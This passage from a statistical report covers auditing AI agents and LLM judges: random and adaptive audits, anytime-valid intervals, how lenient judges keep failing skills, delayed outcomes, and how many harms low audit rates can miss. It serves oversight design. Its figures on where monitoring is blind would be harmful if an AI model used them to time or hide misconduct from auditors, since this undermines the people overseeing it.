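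Weighting cannot correct for actions that have no chance of being observed, so a developer who sees outcomes only for approved actions has to observe some of the rejected ones. Where it is safe, the system could carry out a random 5% of the rejected actions, perhaps in a sandbox, which adds ten outcomes in the example. Averaging the outcomes separately for approved and rejected actions, then weighting each average by the total number of actions in its group, removes the bias and leaves a typical error of about 0.024 (calculated here).

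*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) offers some evidence that randomisation is worth the effort. It describes agents that write their own playbooks of advice, and it uses randomised experiments to decide which advice to keep. Across four settings, average task success was 48.3 out of 100 with experiments and 33.9 when an LLM decided alone. In the three settings where an LLM was also told whether each task had succeeded, the averages were 37.4 with experiments and 26.6 with the LLM. The LLM therefore did worse than the experiments even when it had the outcomes, although three settings are few.

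### Random audits that can stop at any time

When audits are expensive, a developer will want to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval isn't valid if they do, because it assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If the developer recalculates the interval after every audit and uses the result to decide when to stop, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

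*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose confidence intervals stay valid however often the developer checks the results. Humans audit each case with a known probability that never falls below a fixed minimum. In its simplest form, the method predicts each human label from the judges' scores, then applies the same correction that Hu applied to agents' actions, so the estimate is right on average even if every judge is biased.

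To build the interval, the method tests each possible value of the average with a series of imaginary bets. Each series starts with a stake of 1, and its bets are fair if the value is correct, in which case the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method discards every value whose stake has reached 20, and the remaining values form the interval. Since the 5% covers the whole series of bets, the developer can stop at any point.

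In a simulation with 10,000 cases, three judges and a target audit rate of 20%, the method needed an average of 620 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, compared with 880 for uniform random audits with prediction-powered inference. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 labels, 21% fewer than the best alternative. The intervals remained valid when the researchers made all the judges too generous, made their errors highly correlated, or made them all fail on the same 8% of cases.

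The method audits a case more often when past labels suggest that the human verdict is hard to predict. It needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform auditing when the target width was 0.06. A simpler rule, auditing where the judges were unsure, did about as well as uniform auditing. Another simple rule, auditing where the judges disagreed, did markedly worse, and it can't pick out mistakes that all the judges make.

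Keeping the option to stop early requires more labels. Under uniform auditing, the method needed 1,186 labels for an interval 0.07 wide. The researchers needed only about 500 labels for the same width when they used the method's own audit rule and calculated a single interval at the end.

They tested such single intervals at audit rates from 5% to 20%, and at every rate about 95% of them contained the true value. If the same pattern held at 2%, the 200 labels would give an interval about 0.11 wide, by this report's extrapolation. The number of audits matters much more than the rate, so 500 audits would be about as informative for a million similar cases (0.05% of them) as for a smaller set.

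### Audits chosen by a learned model

A developer choosing between prompts or agent configurations could save more by auditing only the cases that help tell them apart. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) studies this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and tries to lose as little as possible while finding the best one. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that lets results for one option inform the estimates for similar ones. After each choice, the learner sees a free diagnostic, such as the category of the request, and decides whether to pay for the true outcome. Outcomes reveal the better option only in some categories, and the learner doesn't know in advance which ones.

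Wu simulated 8,192 rounds with at most 128, 512 or 2,048 audits (about 1.6%, 6% or 25% of rounds). A learner that used the categories had a total loss 44%, 66% and 63% lower, respectively, than a similar learner that ignored them. The learner that used them was a heuristic without a guarantee. With at most 2,048 audits, it lost the equivalent of 25 successes, compared with 262 for a design with a proven limit on its losses.

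However, the simulated learners started with a list of possible models that included the true one. When Wu shifted the true target by 0.05, the heuristic lost 40% more than the learner that ignored the categories, and with a shift of 0.10 it lost 80% more.

The learner also did badly in replays with real judges. On JudgeBench, a collection of judged answers, Wu used 144 labelled cases to fit the models the learner needed. Two versions of the learner then had about 12 and 16 times the loss of one that audited at random. A second replay used 591 labelled language questions and the archived verdicts of 32 LLM judges. Almost all the fitted values hit the limits the method allows, so the method could no longer identify which options were worth testing. Choosing the audits changed their timing but didn't reduce the loss. A simpler model later had a loss 42% below that of random auditing, but Wu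 developed it on the same data after seeing the first results.

An audit rate of 1.6% can therefore be enough if the developer already knows a lot about which cases have informative outcomes. Without that knowledge, it is safer to start with uniform random audits. The developer can later concentrate audits on the more informative cases, as Gao and colleagues do, while keeping a minimum audit probability for every case.

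### Bad skills that a lenient judge keeps

Agents that write their own skills need to discard the bad ones. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, describe a system that retires a skill once it has at least 100 trials and

(successes − failures) / trials ≤ −0.10,

which means a success rate of 45% or less. Over 100 rounds, the system raised Claude Opus 4.7's success on 40 difficult programming tasks from about 26% to 58%. In a harsher version, the system needed only 20 trials and retired any skill that had failed at least as often as it had succeeded. The improvement disappeared, probably because bad luck was enough to retire good skills.

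If a developer sees 2% of outcomes, it takes 5,000 uses of each skill to observe 100 results. Letting a judge decide which trials succeeded would be much quicker. *The Blind Curator* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how a judge's mistakes affect the retirement of skills by adding errors to an exact measure of success in report writing and programming. The system could still retire skills when the errors went in both directions. But when the judge passed too many failures, the system stopped retiring them for poor results, and more data didn't help.

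The rule in *Ratchet* explains why, though the calculation is this report's own. If a skill succeeds with probability p and the judge passes a share f of its failures, its apparent success rate is p + (1 − p)f. A skill that always fails therefore appears to succeed with probability f. If f exceeds 0.45, the system will keep even this skill, given enough trials. The table gives the highest true success rate at which the system would still retire a skill.

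| Judge's error rate | Only false passes | Equal errors in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The judge in the earlier example, which approves 45% of failures, is right at the limit. A skill that works only 10% of the time would appear to work half the time, and the system would keep it.

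A developer might not notice that the system has stopped retiring skills. The system in *Ratchet* writes new skills only after it has seen several similar failures, so a judge that passes failures can also leave it with too few to write new skills. Zhang and colleagues found that the quality of the agent's work fell only where this happened. Elsewhere it held steady, and no overall measure showed that retirement had stopped.

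They recommend testing the judge before deployment by planting known defects and counting how many it passes. This takes few cases. If a judge passes 5 of 30 planted defects, the 95% interval for f runs from about 6% to 35%, which is below 45%. But real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the developer should also include some real ones.

False passes also do harm when a judge is used to select among attempts. In a test reported in *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a judge reviewed ten attempts at each task, and the system picked one at random from those the judge had passed. Refined instructions reduced the judge's false passes from 105 to 71. With the most refined version, the chosen attempt was a real success 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% for a judge without such instructions.

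Rare successes can also lead a system to retire skills that help. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a published rule that retires a skill if success rates with and without it differ by less than 0.10. On 59 tasks, the rule retired 31 skills. For 28 of them, no attempt had fully succeeded with or without the skill, so the rule was comparing zero with zero. Scores for partial success showed that these skills helped on average. Partial scores are a practical remedy when full successes are rare, because every attempt provides some information. However, removing the 31 skills didn't noticeably lower the agent's benchmark score, so it is uncertain how much the mistake matters in practice.

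### Outcomes that arrive late

Some outcomes are only delayed. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 support tickets, and a ticket counts as a failure if the customer reopens it. In the past, 40% of reopenings came in the first week. After a week, customers have reopened 60 tickets. Counting the other 940 as successes gives a failure rate of 6%, which is almost certainly too low. Dividing 60 by 0.40 gives an estimate of 150 eventual reopenings, or 15%, but when few results have arrived, each new one can change this kind of estimate a lot.

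Insurers have the same problem with accidents whose claims take years to settle. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method keeps the results so far and uses a prior estimate only for the part that has yet to arrive:

expected total = results so far + (1 − F) × prior estimate,

where F is the share of results that normally arrives by this time. If the judge predicted 100 reopenings, the method gives 60 + 0.60 × 100 = 120. This is also a credibility blend, with a weight of F on the scaled-up figure, since 0.40 × 150 + 0.60 × 100 is again 120. The judge's weight falls with time, as on a fixed timetable, but at the speed at which this kind of outcome usually arrives.

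The method works well if the prior estimate is good. In simulations by Van Oirbeek and Verdonck, its intervals were about half as wide as those from scaling up and almost as reliable. But when the prior estimate was wrong by 20%, the intervals contained the true value 25 to 50 percentage points less often, and adding more data did not correct this. A biased judge would cause the same problem, because its error enters every batch of unfinished results.

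One remedy, which actuaries call the Cape Cod method, is to calculate the prior estimate from the data themselves, pooled over many batches. Its intervals fell short by only 6.2 percentage points with ten years of data and 3.4 with fifteen. A developer could similarly correct the judge's forecasts using tickets old enough for all their outcomes to be known.

The early results are evidence about the judge too. A forecast of 100 implied 40 reopenings in the first week, not 60, but the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method still uses the original forecast for the remaining weeks. If reopenings arrive independently and the judge's forecasts are typically off by 30, the best weight on the scaled-up figure is

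Z = F / (F + 100/30²) = 0.40/0.51 = 0.78.

The revised forecast is then 0.78 × 150 + 0.22 × 100 = 139, and the expected total is 60 + 0.60 × 139 = 143 (this report's calculation). With only a few tickets, Z would be small and the original method would be nearly right.

All of these estimates depend on F. If a new version of the agent makes mistakes that take longer to surface, the old F will be too high and the new version will look safer than it is.

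### Harms that nobody has seen yet

Serious harms may be so rare that the record contains none. If an agent has taken 300 observed actions without causing harm, the developer can't conclude that the risk is zero. With a harm rate of p, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 0.00994, so a rate of nearly 1% is still plausible. The 95% upper limit after n harmless actions is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 observed actions without harm, or 150,000 actions in total if the developer sees 2% of them. Meeting the insurers' standard for full credibility, 1,082 events, would take over a million observed actions at a harm rate of one in 1,000.

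A record without harms also breaks the formula for K. The estimated outcome noise, p(1 − p), is zero, so K is zero, the outcomes get all the weight, and the estimated risk is exactly zero. This is the opposite of the infinite K above, and a prior again prevents it. Suppose the judge estimates the risk at 0.5% and is typically off by about 0.5 percentage points. Its estimate then gets as much weight as 199 outcomes. After 300 harmless actions, the blended estimate is 0.2% and the 95% upper limit is 0.6% (worked out here). The outcomes alone would give an upper limit of 1%. The improvement comes entirely from the judge, so it is only as trustworthy as the judge's record on harms.

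The same limit applies to tests of a judge. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an automatic measure of quality by training it to agree with ten trusted examples and checking it against others held out of training. Agents that used this measure to improve their skills improved 88% to 110% as much as they did with correct answers or the best available scoring guide. Without the safeguards around the trusted examples, the measure became useless. Ten examples were enough to guide improvement, but they are too few to certify a judge, because a judge that gets all ten right could still have an error rate of up to 26%.

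The audit rate does matter for harms that have already happened. If an agent has caused H harms and each action is audited independently with probability q, the chance that the audits miss every harm is (1 − q)^H. The table shows the largest H for which this chance is at least 5% (calculated here).

| Share of actions audited at random | Harms that the audits could all miss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 298 |
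| 2% | 148 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 50% | 4 |

These numbers don't depend on how many actions the agent has taken. A clean record at a 2% audit rate can't rule out 148 harms, whether the agent has run for a week or a year. If even a dozen unnoticed harms would be unacceptable, the developer needs to audit more than 20% of actions or find the harms some other way.

Auditing flagged actions at a higher rate than others gives a more precise estimate of the harm rate from the same number of audits, as long as the developer knows each action's probability of being audited. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and the judge flags 5,000 actions, including 80 of the harmful ones. With 2,000 uniform audits, the developer would expect to find two harms, and the typical error in the estimated harm rate would be 71% of the true rate. The best split is about 625 audits of flagged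 actions and 1,375 of the rest, which reduces the typical error to 45%, about the same as 5,000 uniform audits would give (calculated for this report). More than two-thirds of the audits still go to actions the judge didn't flag, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 harms it missed among those 95,000 actions.
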